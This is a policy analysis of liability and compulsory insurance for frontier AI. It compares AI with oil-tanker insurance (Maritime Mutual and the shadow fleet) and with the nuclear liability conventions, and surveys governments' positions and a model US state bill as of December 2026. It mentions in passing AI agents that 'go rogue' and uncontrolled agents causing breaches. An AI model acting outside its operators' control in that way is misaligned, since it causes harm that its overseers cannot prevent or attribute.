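Maritime Mutual, by contrast, is a real insurer. Paul Rankin, a British marine insurance veteran, set up its headquarters in Auckland in 2004. It says it covers about 6,000 ships, roughly 8% of them tankers. *Iran, Russia and the New Zealand insurer that kept their sanctioned oil* (Carsten, Craymer and colleagues, 2025), a Reuters investigation, used leaked emails, Russian port records and shipping databases to identify 231 tankers that Maritime Mutual had covered since 2018. A Finnish think tank found that 130 of them had carried Iranian or Russian energy products after sanctions began. Western governments had blacklisted 621 shadow-fleet tankers by July 2025. Maritime Mutual had at some point covered 97 tankers under sanctions, including 48 that it was covering on the day they were blacklisted.

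Carrying Russian oil doesn't always breach sanctions, because Western rules allow insurance for cargoes sold below a price cap. Reuters reached no conclusion about whether Maritime Mutual had broken the law. The company "categorically denies" breaching sanctions. According to interest.co.nz, it also said it had never knowingly insured ships carrying sanctioned Iranian or Russian products.

Maritime Mutual told Reuters that it does not cover any ship that breaches sanctions, including the ships Reuters had asked about, or any ship carrying Iranian oil. Its policies end automatically if a government sanctions the ship. If that is right, a tanker could enter port with a genuine certificate from a solvent insurer and have no cover for that voyage. The *Nesa R3*'s insurer gave a similar reason for refusing to pay. Where the convention applies, the right to sue the insurer directly should defeat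 such a defence, but victims of a spill would first have to win that argument in court. Reuters found no case in which Maritime Mutual had paid a claim for a sanctioned ship or one that had carried Iranian or Russian energy products, but it may have missed the claims, or there may have been none.

Members of Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, reinsured Maritime Mutual, so it could draw on more than its own money. It had a respectable address in New Zealand, but no supervisor there checked its finances, because the country's law covers only insurers that do business there and Maritime Mutual sold only abroad. In July 2025 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2025) allowed it to keep "insurance" in its name if it told customers clearly that it was neither licensed nor supervised. In Europe, the home supervisor at least has a legal duty to oversee an insurer's foreign business.

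### What governments did next

New Zealand police searched the company's offices in October 2025. Days later its board decided to stop covering shadow-fleet ships and any ship carrying Russian oil. Britain imposed sanctions on the company on 24 February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). The sanctions include an asset freeze and extend to an affiliate in Gibraltar (Bayer, 2026, *UK sanctions NZ insurer over alleged links to 'dark fleet'*). The freeze may deter other insurers, but it could also make it harder for people harmed by the thousands of ordinary ships the company insures to collect compensation.

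Other measures target the ships. Britain sanctioned 44 more tankers in October 2025. A registry with more than 8,500 ships stopped accepting oil tankers over 15 years old, and several registries now tell each other which ships they have rejected. France fined the owner of the tanker *Tagor* €1 million before releasing it, and Britain is prosecuting the captain of the *Smyrtos*, according to Duane Morris' *EU*.

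So far these measures seem to have moved some of the problem to other registries. The number of ships that port inspectors detain has stayed roughly steady for two years, while several small registries with poor records have gained many ships that evade sanctions. A strict registry can protect its reputation by turning a bad tanker away, but the tanker can keep sailing under another flag.

### Guidance on which insurers to accept

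The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, advises governments on how to judge insurers. It circulated guidelines in *Implementation of the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, the 2001 Bunkers Convention* (2014) and published a revised version in June 2024. Under the guidelines, a state that receives a certificate from an insurer outside the International Group should check that both the insurer and the document meet certain criteria. One criterion is that the document states that the insurance is in force and satisfies the relevant convention.

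The guidelines depend on flag states to apply them, but many of those states don't know what the conventions require, according to *Revised IMO guidelines for accepting insurance certificates*, from IUMI, the marine insurers' international association. A flag state also earns fees from the ships on its register and may be far from any coast they pollute. If another member state doubts that an insurer could pay, the convention lets it ask to consult the flag state, but this doesn't let it cancel the certificate.

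In November 2025 Türkiye asked the fund's members to share lists of reliable insurers. Two delegations offered to disclose which insurers they accept under their national rules. Some states already keep such lists. For example, Singapore's maritime authority lists the insurers it recognises for seafarers' cover, including the International Group's clubs (MPA, 2025).

The minutes published by IOPC Funds (2025) record the objections to a shared list of insurers. One delegation expected many doubtful insurers to get onto the list, because some flag states already accept them, and to look more legitimate as a result. It added that its own law gave officials no clear basis for refusing an insurer that was entitled to do business. Others worried that a list would go out of date or expose its publisher to lawsuits. A list of every insurer that any member accepts would indeed be only as strict as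 the most lenient member. Requiring several countries to approve each insurer would avoid this, but it could shut out sound insurers that a rival government disliked.

The fund's director thought it premature to publish a list and said IMO should deal with the matter. IMO's representative had already told the meeting that IMO had finished its work on the guidelines, though members could raise the issue in a wider review of rules on substandard ships. Most delegations preferred that route, so Türkiye's proposal produced no list.

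### Ships and AI models

A tanker has to enter a port to deliver its oil, and officials there can hold it until its papers are in order. This gives even a small country some power over a foreign shipowner. But an AI developer can serve customers over a network without sending anything the country's officials could detain. They could block the service, but the model would keep running elsewhere and could still attack computers in the country.

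Some ships avoid port inspection because international law generally lets them sail past a coast without stopping. The countries most exposed to a tanker spill may therefore never have the ship in port. IMO is working on rules that would require ships to send their insurance certificates to traffic controllers on shore. A developer abroad is in a similar position to a tanker that passes offshore. But a tanker is a single object that a navy can follow, whereas someone who steals a model can run copies in several countries. The thief won't insure the copies, and the original developer's policy might not cover what they do.

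In other ways AI developers would be easier to check than shipowners. Training a frontier model takes a lot of money and equipment, so governments usually know who the leading developers are, whereas they did not know who was responsible for the *Gulfstream*. Having few developers would also mean few policies, so officials could check each one.

The sums in shipping are much smaller. The fund has paid £823 million over more than 45 years, roughly a tenth of the $10 billion of cover that McCluskey wanted for a single laboratory. Tanker spills also happen one at a time, so importers can pay for one before the next. A fault in a widely used model could cause losses in all the contributing countries at once, when each needed its money at home.

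The oil fund does not need every major power as a member. The United States attends its meetings only as an observer and runs its own system, and China has joined only for Hong Kong. The fund can still compensate people in Oman or Tobago because their governments belong to it and importers in other member states supply the money. A similar fund for AI could compensate victims without American or Chinese members, if the remaining countries were willing to pay. But those countries would have much less power to make American and Chinese developers buy sound insurance.

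## Why do some liability treaties take effect and others not?

Governments agreed a treaty on hazardous cargoes at sea in 1996 and revised it in 2010, but it won't take effect until 29 November 2027. The first treaty on nuclear accidents took effect less than eight years after it was agreed. Liability treaties have tended to advance when companies wanted the legal protection the treaties offered and when the required insurance was small enough for insurers to supply. Frontier AI developers already do business without such protection, and the cover that McCluskey proposed for them is far more than insurers sell.

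### The nuclear conventions

Radiation can cross a border, and the people it harms then need to know which country's court will hear their claim, which law applies and which company owes them money. Three conventions answer these questions in advance. Most members of the Paris Convention (1960) are in western Europe, and most members of the Vienna Convention (1963) are elsewhere. Any country can join the Convention on Supplementary Compensation (1997) if its own law follows the same principles. WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a fact sheet from the nuclear transport industry, sets out the rules they share:

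- The operator of the plant is strictly liable, though victims must still prove that the accident caused their harm.
- Nobody except the operator is liable (channelling), so victims can't sue the company that supplied a faulty part.
- A country may cap what its operators owe, as long as the cap isn't below the convention's minimum. Germany, Japan and Switzerland have no cap.
- The operator must hold insurance or other financial security that its government accepts.
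- The courts of the country where the accident happened hear all the claims, and other members must enforce their judgments.
- Victims generally have ten years to claim. The current Paris and Vienna texts allow 30 years for injuries.

Suppose a French-made pump fails at a reactor in Slovenia and the accident contaminates a farm in Italy. All three countries belong to the Paris Convention, so the farmer would sue the Slovenian operator in a Slovenian court. The farmer wouldn't have to explain what went wrong with the pump, and couldn't sue the French manufacturer.

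The minimum amounts in this table come from WNTI. The dates and membership figures come from OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020), IAEA's *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* and World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*. The last is an industry body's account, updated to April 2026.

| Convention | Adopted | Took effect | Members | Lowest cap a country may set for an operator |
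|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1960 | 1968 (current version 2022) | 16 | €700 million |
| Vienna, original | 1963 | 1977 | 46 (March 2024) | $5 million at the 1963 gold price |
| Vienna, revised | 1997 | 2003 | 17 | 300 million SDR (about $420 million) |
| Supplementary Compensation | 1997 | 2015 | 12 | 300 million SDR |

Public money can add to these sums. Thirteen of the 16 Paris members also belong to the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which raises the total for one accident to €1.5 billion. Under the 1997 supplementary convention, members pay into an international fund after an accident, mainly at 300 SDR for each megawatt of heat their reactors can produce. Half of the fund is reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency.

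China, Iran, Pakistan, South Africa and South Korea have nuclear power but belong to none of these conventions, according to the World Nuclear Association's list. China, South Africa and South Korea have similar rules in their own law, but China's cap on the operator's liability was reported in 2015 as only 300 million yuan (€44 million), with the state adding up to 800 million yuan.

No big accident has yet tested the conventions. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all happened in countries that belonged to none of them at the time. Fukushima's operator, Tepco, had unlimited liability under Japanese law but had to hold only ¥120 billion of financial security. By late 2025 evacuees had received more than ¥11 trillion, so that security would have covered about 1% of their compensation. Most of the money came through a new state-backed body, and Tepco may need up to 42 years to repay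 it.

### What disasters changed

Governments do not always need a disaster before they write a liability treaty. The wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967 led to an oil-spill treaty in 1969, but governments wrote the Paris and Vienna conventions long before Three Mile Island because they already feared what a reactor accident could do.

Chernobyl led governments to adopt new nuclear liability treaties, but not all of them took effect quickly. At the time of the accident in 1986, Paris Convention members owed nothing under that convention to victims in Vienna Convention countries, and vice versa. Governments adopted a protocol linking the two conventions in 1988, and it took effect in 1992. In 1997 they adopted the supplementary convention and the revised Vienna Convention. Pressure to act then faded, and the supplementary convention took more than 17 years to get enough ratifications to take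 effect.

Japan ended that wait by joining in 2015, four years after Fukushima. Its foreign minister had said in 2013 that joining would make it easier for foreign companies to help dismantle the plant and treat contaminated water. Those companies were worried about being sued, so even here the disaster led Japan to join partly by giving it a reason to protect them.

The Hazardous and Noxious Substances (HNS) Convention, a treaty on hazardous cargoes, provides weaker evidence. Only eight countries had joined the 2010 version by the beginning of April 2026. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden brought the number to the required 12 that month, according to the IMO. The announcement by HNS Convention (2026) includes a photograph of the *Solong* and *Stena Immaculate*, two ships involved in an accident in March 2025. The accident may have helped, but four neighbouring countries ratifying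 in the same month could equally reflect years of preparation.

A disaster can also make a treaty harder to comply with, because insurers withdraw. Five months after Fukushima, Japan's nuclear insurance pool announced it would not renew Tepco's cover, so in January 2012 Tepco had to deposit the whole ¥120 billion itself.

AI has had no accident on the scale of Chernobyl. If one happened, governments would probably become more willing to agree on a liability treaty, while insurers became less willing to sell the cover it required. Judging by the nuclear conventions, governments can draft a treaty beforehand, but Chernobyl's aftermath suggests they would have only a few years after the accident to get it ratified.

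### Whether a small number of operators helps

The HNS Convention may have been delayed partly because it takes much more work to administer than the Paris Convention. As of April 2026 the Paris Convention applied to about 92 working reactors in nine countries, run by a few power companies. The HNS Convention will require insurance certificates for about 65,000 ships, according to Freight News' *IMO treaty on hazardous cargo takes effect in 2027*. Members also have to report how much hazardous cargo their companies receive, because those companies will pay into a fund like the one for oil spills.

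But the supplementary nuclear convention also has few operators to supervise, and it took as long to take effect as the 2010 version of the HNS Convention will have taken. Having few operators makes a treaty easier to run, but it doesn't give governments much reason to ratify it.

Frontier AI looks closer to nuclear power, since only a handful of developers would need supervision under a treaty. That number could be much larger if the treaty also covered companies that adapt published models, because anyone with enough computing power can do that. A treaty limited to the original developers would be simple to run, but it would have to specify whether they are still liable after someone else has changed the model.

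### What companies wanted from a treaty

Tran recounts that American companies hesitated to build nuclear plants in the 1950s because one accident could have bankrupted them. Insurers wouldn't cover the whole risk, and the federal government didn't want unlimited liability either. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 resolved this with private insurance up to a limit and a government guarantee above it. This arrangement capped the industry's liability and gave the public a guaranteed source of compensation.

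Companies that sell reactors abroad gain even more from channelling. If a plant in a country without such a rule has an accident, victims may sue the foreign supplier, which is often richer than the operator. This wish for protection appears repeatedly in recent decisions to join the supplementary convention:

- The United Kingdom became a member on 1 January 2026. The UK government's *Notice of commencement entry into force of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026) gives more confidence to private investors and suppliers as a benefit.
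- Poland has given an American consortium the contract for its first nuclear plant. Membership would put both countries under the same liability rules, according to the European Parliament's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment* (2026).
- India passed a law in 2010 that let an operator recover money from its suppliers, contrary to the international conventions. It joined the supplementary convention in 2016 and repealed that law in December 2025.

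The same motive can produce an international scheme quickly in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccine manufacturers faced possible lawsuits in many countries, which could have slowed production. The World Health Organization, UNICEF and the vaccine-sharing programme Covax set up schemes that compensated people for injuries without requiring proof of fault. Manufacturers had a lot of bargaining power because governments badly wanted the vaccines.

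AI developers already train models and sell them around the world without a liability cap, so they don't need the offer of protection to build. A treaty modelled on the nuclear conventions would give them little that they lack today, while making them strictly liable and requiring them to pay an insurance premium.

Developers might come to favor a single treaty with a cap if several large countries separately imposed strict liability without one, because they would then face different rules in each country and claims of unlimited size. The history of nuclear power supports the idea that national laws come before a treaty, since the American law came three years before the Paris Convention. Robin Hanson's proposal would be harder for developers to accept than a treaty that limits damages, as the nuclear treaties do, because his formula multiplies them.

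### Starting with sums that insurers could supply

The original Paris Convention capped an operator's liability at 15 million SDR, about $21 million at the April 2026 exchange rate. British insurers had already formed a pool in 1956 to combine their capacity for nuclear risks, and other countries copied it. Because of the cap and the pools, insurers were able to sell the cover that governments required.

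Countries later raised the amount of cover they require for nuclear plants, and several still don't rely on insurance alone. Germany requires €2.5 billion of financial security for each plant, of which insurance provides only €256 million. Canada requires C$1 billion, half of which can be in forms other than insurance. The Swiss government took on part of the cover because the international reinsurance pool couldn't supply enough.

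By this standard, insurers could support an AI treaty now if it initially required very little coverage. Munich Re's $50 million limit for AI errors is more than double the original Paris cap, although the policy is meant for a different kind of loss. But McCluskey's minimum of $10 billion is more than ten times what the Paris Convention requires today, even after six decades of nuclear insurance.

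Starting with low amounts is risky if the treaty is hard to amend. The original Vienna Convention still has its 1963 minimum of $5 million in gold value. Members of the Paris Convention agreed in 2004 to raise theirs to €700 million, but the new amount didn't apply until every member had ratified it, nearly 18 years later. Limits for AI cover could change several times in 18 months. An AI treaty would need a way to raise its amounts without every member ratifying the change, such as a formula or a committee vote.

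### Which countries have to join

The supplementary convention could not take effect until it had at least five members whose reactors could together produce 400 gigawatts of heat. This rule kept a few countries with little nuclear power from starting a fund that would have had almost no money. It also made the convention depend on the big nuclear countries, which disagreed with each other.

The United States supported the supplementary convention, while France preferred the Paris Convention and the protocol linking it to Vienna. Countries that belonged to neither system waited to see which would win. The two governments issued a joint statement in August 2013 to end the dispute, and the supplementary convention took effect less than two years later. The World Nuclear Association blames the rivalry for the lack of progress, and the timing supports this, though it was Japan's membership that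 finally met the threshold for taking effect.

The drafters had also included an exception that let the United States join the convention without changing its law. State laws there don't allow full channelling, so under Price-Anderson the operator bears the cost of an accident but victims can still sue other companies.

A liability treaty can take effect without the largest countries if its drafters don't require them to join. HNS Convention listed 13 members at the end of June 2026. They had enough shipping and cargo to meet the treaty's thresholds without China, Japan, South Korea or the United States. This approach would be much less useful for AI, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave out the governments with the most direct power over the leading developers.

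An AI treaty could copy the nuclear threshold and take effect only once its members together have a certain share of the world's AI computing power. If that share could only be reached with both of two big rival countries, each could join knowing that it wouldn't be bound while the other stayed out. But either one could also block the treaty by waiting.

Countries without a nuclear industry raised a different objection, that they should not have to pay for accidents at other countries' reactors. AI negotiators would hear a similar objection. The supplementary convention required most of these countries to contribute to its fund, and the Embassy of Ghana's *Ghana signs amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* describes this as a real barrier for African countries, only three of which had joined.

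In January 2026 the members agreed to drop the charge for countries without reactors. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026) calculates that this will cost the fund about £4,000 per accident, because Benin and Montenegro are the only current members affected. Richer countries without reactors would have owed more, but reactor capacity determines 90% of the fund. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026) requires all 12 members to ratify even this small change.

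Most countries have no frontier developer. If an AI fund charged only frontier developers or the countries that have them, other countries could join at almost no cost and their citizens would gain a right to compensation. But this arrangement would make the treaty even less attractive to the United States and China.

### Trout's case for copying nuclear law

Cristian Trout calls the nuclear liability system a successful precedent. Like nuclear law, he would cap developers' liability and make it exclusive. His plan in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* covers only what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have.

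Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays, so a liability cap need not make developers careless. If the law sets the cap well above what a developer could pay on its own and requires insurance up to that amount, the developer has more at stake than it would under unlimited liability without insurance. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful; it would mostly raise premiums and discourage development.

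Exclusive liability also lets insurers put their whole capacity behind one policy. Otherwise, one accident could lead to claims against the developer, its cloud provider and several of its customers, all insured by the same companies.

Trout's most distinctive argument is that pooling would help insurers supervise safety. He expects that AI catastrophes, like nuclear ones, will be too large for any one insurer to cover, so insurers will have to form a pool. Members of a pool don't compete with each other, so they can share the cost of safety research and inspections without a rival benefiting for free. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of about 60 companies, inspects reactors and sends recommendations to their owners.

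A mutual insurer owned by American nuclear companies requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that does its own inspections. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

This is good evidence that insurers and their customers can improve safety together, but weaker evidence that the system can pay for a catastrophe. American insurance pools have paid just over $150 million in claims and legal costs since 1957, including about $71 million after Three Mile Island. The total is less than a thousandth of Trout's $200 billion.

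The American system is meant to provide much more than that. Each reactor has $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, all operators must contribute up to $158 million for every reactor they run. The insurance and contributions together come to about $15.5 billion. Roughly 95 reactors share the $15 billion in contributions, but if five AI developers had to raise the same amount, each would owe $3 billion. Anthropic could pay that today. A smaller developer might not be able to, and a disaster that turned customers or governments against AI could reduce all five companies' income just when they had to pay.

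### Tran's objections

Tran agrees that nuclear law is a possible model for AI but doubts it would transfer easily. One difficulty is deciding which events an AI treaty would cover. Nuclear damage comes from ionising radiation, which instruments can detect. But if criminals use a model to write part of the software that shuts down a hospital, the developer and the victims may disagree about whether the attack is an AI incident. Trout suggests criteria such as the size of the loss, the type of technical failure and whether the event affected critical infrastructure. Those would settle many cases, but including accidents that "easily could have" been catastrophic would lead to disputes about what might have happened.

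Tran also asks who should bear the liability. A nuclear operator has the money to insure its large plant, but the company that deploys an AI system may be a start-up in a poor country. Tran thinks tracing responsibility through the many companies involved may be close to impossible. This is a strong objection to making deployers liable, but a weaker one to Trout's plan, which avoids the need to trace responsibility by making only the developer liable.

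But the developer may not control what others do with its model. Germany and Austria objected during the drafting of the Paris Convention that channelling would excuse companies whose carelessness caused an accident. With AI, such a company could be one that removed a model's safeguards before reselling it. A treaty could let the developer recover money from that company afterwards, as the nuclear conventions allow in narrow cases, though a small company might have no money to pay.

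Tran argues that public money is harder to justify for AI than for vaccines or electricity because private companies would keep the profits while taxpayers covered the losses. American nuclear law offers a partial solution by requiring nuclear suppliers to reimburse the government if an accident abroad obliges the United States to pay into the supplementary fund. A country that joined an AI fund could likewise recover its contribution from its AI developers.

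Tran's objection about rivalry between the United States and China has no such legal remedy. Each country may fear that a common liability rule would slow its developers more than the other's, and neither can easily check what the other's laboratories are doing.

Nuclear insurers have cooperated in some cases where governments haven't. China belongs to no nuclear liability convention, but both China and Russia take part in the international system through which national nuclear insurance pools share risks. Reinsurers could likewise ask a Chinese AI developer for safety information before covering it, even without a treaty. But they would ask only about the risks they agreed to cover, and foreign victims would gain no right to claim from them.

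## Who would negotiate an AI agreement, and what divides them?

As of December 2026, several governments are discussing who should pay for harm done by AI, but none of the main ones appears to have proposed compulsory insurance. The American government wants developers to face lawsuits under existing law. The European Union has withdrawn a proposed law that would have made such lawsuits easier. France has persuaded a few other countries to promise clearer rules on cross-border harm. China's position on liability is unclear.

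### Where governments stand in December 2026

President Trump's administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, urged a House committee not to give AI laboratories a "blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He said the laboratories were asking for an exemption. OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for AI harm, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently asked for a narrower waiver, covering certain conversations about safety. JawaPos' *Trump Tak Beri Perlindungan Hukum Pengembang AI* (2026) reports that Bessent also said OpenAI's managers, not its agents, were responsible for the July breach of Hugging Face.

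On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so victims can't base a claim on it. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took a harder tone. It told companies to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but didn't specify what would happen to companies that didn't comply.

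Victims may find existing American law hard to use. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents settle who pays when an agent goes rogue or how careful its developer had to be. Congress is drafting bills, but they were unlikely to advance soon, according to an October article on the legal news site Mondaq. The American position falls well short of Robin Hanson's proposal because it includes neither strict liability for frontier AI nor a duty to insure.

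The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive shortly after a summit in Paris in February 2025. Industry leaders and politicians, including the American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised Europe's approach as excessive regulation, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. After this year's incidents with AI agents, several members of the European Parliament want a new law. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, names Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak among the critics of the current rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, thinks the EU's AI Act already deals with the risks from autonomous agents. Since August the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under that Act, but these fines don't compensate people who are harmed.

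The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap by making producers, including software companies, strictly liable for harm from defective products. Tran sees the reform as a sign that legislators recognise how hard it is for people harmed by AI to gather evidence. Victims must still prove a defect, though courts can presume one in some cases. The directive doesn't require producers to carry insurance.

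France has done the most to put cross-border harm on the agenda. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting in Paris and online that ended with the "Paris call for AI safety and security". According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), policymakers promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, in order to protect victims and give companies legal certainty. In an interview broadcast on 1 December, Macron said that liability should fall first on AI companies, not on executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman (Insurance Journal, *AI Liability Should Fall First on AI Companies, Not CEOs*, 2026).

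Six governments signed the call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten AI companies also signed, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The French announcement set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has argued for forcing AI companies to buy nuclear-style insurance, also attended, but accounts of the call don't mention an insurance requirement.

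Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the meeting he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so it is a more useful place to negotiate than the Paris group. But Burnham has talked about international standards and the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, not about who pays after an accident. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed technical cooperation and said countries could supervise models in different ways.

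China is encouraging its insurers to cover AI at home, but that doesn't show whether it would accept foreign claims against its developers. In September Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed trade and AI for about 12 hours and agreed on a formal dialogue, with a channel for handling AI safety incidents. Bessent wanted the two countries to agree first on the main dangers, such as uncontrolled agents and attacks by non-state groups. The channel could help establish the facts of a cross-border accident, which any liability claim would need, but Bessent didn't mention compensation.

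### A bill that other countries could copy

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a more concrete text in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill for American states. It declares frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, and makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. They can't defend themselves by arguing that a model acted on its own. Harm counts as catastrophic if it includes at least one of the following:

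- the deaths of 100 or more people
- serious injury or illness for 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or build up over 12 months. Victims could sue individually or as a group within six years of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury. The state's attorney general could also seek civil penalties, normally up to $5 million per violation.

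The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary, explains why the institute wants more than product liability. Developers keep their design, training and safety decisions secret, so victims have little chance of proving negligence or a defect. Under the bill, victims would not have to prove either, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

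The thresholds exclude many of the accidents that Hanson hoped would make developers more careful. A model that did $900 million of property damage, hurt nobody and left critical infrastructure running would fall outside the bill. The July attack on Hugging Face probably would too. Victims could still sue under other laws, but they would again have to prove carelessness or a defect.

The bill does not require insurance, although according to its summary no insurer can absorb the worst failures. It therefore does nothing about developers that cannot pay the damages they owe. A country that copied the bill could add an insurance requirement, but because of the bill's thresholds, insurers would have to pay under the new law only after catastrophes, the losses they are least able to cover.

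Other countries would also have to do some legal work to adopt the text. It borrows the American definition of critical infrastructure and relies on a common-law concept of abnormally dangerous activities, which many countries would have to replace with their own. The central rule is simple enough to adopt elsewhere, but its details settle questions on which governments have opposing interests.

### Which developers pay, and how much

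The bill covers developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 29 days to reach that total. The draft puts the figure in square brackets, so a legislature can choose another.

A high threshold suits start-ups and governments that hope to build an AI industry, because their companies could grow for years before the rule applied to them. The largest American developers would bear most of the cost. A lower threshold would protect more victims, but it would also cover companies that can't afford much insurance. Governments could instead define coverage by what a model can do, which would include dangerous models that were cheap to train. They would then have to agree on tests, and a developer whose model scored close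 to the cutoff would have a reason to dispute the results.

Neither the bill nor Hanson's formula caps damages, but Cristian Trout wants a cap. Who gains from one depends on the developer's wealth, and the richest developers have the most to gain. Suppose an accident does $50 billion of harm and the developer has $10 billion. With unlimited liability and no insurance, victims collect $10 billion. With a $30 billion cap and insurance that reliably pays up to that amount, they collect $30 billion. But if the developer has $131 billion, roughly what one blogger estimated for Anthropic, victims would collect the full $50 billion without a cap, so the cap costs them $20 billion.

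Insurers would also want a liability cap. But Bessent's opposition to a liability exemption would make it awkward for the United States to accept a cap, even when victims would get more money under one.

### Misuse, open models and state laboratories

When a customer uses a model to attack someone, the developer can blame the customer, who can in turn blame the model. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether American law makes AI companies responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. It is also unsettled whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

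The model bill puts this new liability on the developer alone. Cloud providers, ordinary users and businesses that deploy an AI model are exempt, though other laws still apply to them. The bill also voids contracts that would make customers reimburse the developer. These rules suit countries that import AI, since local businesses avoid a large new liability and victims can claim from a richer company abroad. Countries with frontier developers would prefer customers to share the cost.

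Nuclear law offers a precedent for the stricter rule. No convention excuses a plant's operator from liability because terrorists attacked the plant, Tran notes, since the operator is considered best placed to protect it. An AI developer can likewise monitor customers who use its model over a network, but it has much less control once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy.

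The bill makes a developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes during the five years after release. An insurer would have to price five years of use by strangers, and neither it nor the developer could recall the copies. Some developers would probably stop publishing their best models, which would hurt the researchers and small companies that use them. Many of these users are in countries that can't afford to train their own models.

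China would have a strong reason to resist this rule because Chinese companies publish many of the best open models. The United States might also resist. Bessent told the House committee that he wanted more American open models, partly to "push back against China". An exemption for open models would satisfy both governments, but anyone harmed by a modified copy might then be able to sue only the person who modified it.

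State-run laboratories are an even harder case, and the model bill doesn't mention them. Countries usually can't be sued in each other's courts, except over commercial activities and a few other matters. If a treaty covered only private developers, a government could train its most dangerous models in a military laboratory and avoid the rule. The exemption would favour countries with large state programmes, and private developers could fairly complain that only they had to insure.

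A government with a sound budget doesn't need an insurer, because it could promise in the treaty to pay for its laboratories' accidents and give up its immunity from those claims. Tran finds public money easier to justify when the state itself runs or benefits from the risky activity than when it rescues a private company. But a claim might require a government to disclose what a military model can do. The United States and China refused to sign even a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*. Neither seems likely, then, to let foreign judges examine its military laboratories.

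### Which courts decide

The nuclear conventions send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened, but an AI accident may not have an obvious location. Suppose a model trained in California runs on servers in Ireland, and a customer in Singapore uses it to shut down a hospital in Kenya. A rule based on where the damage occurred would send the case to Kenya, which would be most convenient for the patients, but the developer might have no assets there to seize. The developer would probably prefer California, where the patients would need foreign lawyers and might face an unfamiliar law.

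The model bill applies if a resident of the state suffered the harm, if any part of the harm happened there, or if people there could access the model. If 30 countries copied that last condition, the laws of all 30 might apply to one accident, even if most of them had no victims. Developers would face overlapping lawsuits, and the first claimants to win might take money that later ones needed. A single court could divide a limited sum fairly. Countries without frontier developers would gain most from a rule based on the place of damage, provided the developer's home country agreed to enforce the judgment.

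### Small insurance markets and Chinese suspicion

Tran objects that a high insurance requirement could exclude countries with little capital. The same objection applies to requirements for public money. Under the Paris Convention and its supplement, the state must provide at least €500 million on top of the private cover. A small country's insurers may be unable to sell the private cover, and its government may be unable to afford its contribution, especially if the accident has also cut its tax revenue.

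The objection is weaker for frontier developers than for nuclear plants, because very few small countries have a frontier developer, and a company that can pay for a training run of 10²⁶ operations can afford to look for insurance abroad. The objection is stronger if the treaty also covers the smaller businesses that deploy models. It also matters to a country that wants a frontier developer later and would not want to sign a treaty that would keep it out of the industry.

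Accepting foreign insurers or lowering the requirement for poorer countries would help, but would bring back the problems of weak insurers and of developers moving to the most lenient country. A safer concession would be to keep the same requirement for every frontier developer and excuse countries that have no frontier developer from providing the state layer.

Peter McCluskey worried that China would see an insurance rule as an attempt to hold back its AI industry. The worry is reasonable, because if the rule accepted only insurers and reinsurers that Western supervisors approved, those supervisors could stop a Chinese laboratory by rejecting its policy. Sanctions on the laboratory's insurer could have the same effect, and the insurers of some oil tankers have already been sanctioned. In June the Trump administration also barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, according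 to SecurityWeek. After that, a Chinese official might doubt that an American insurance proposal was only about safety.

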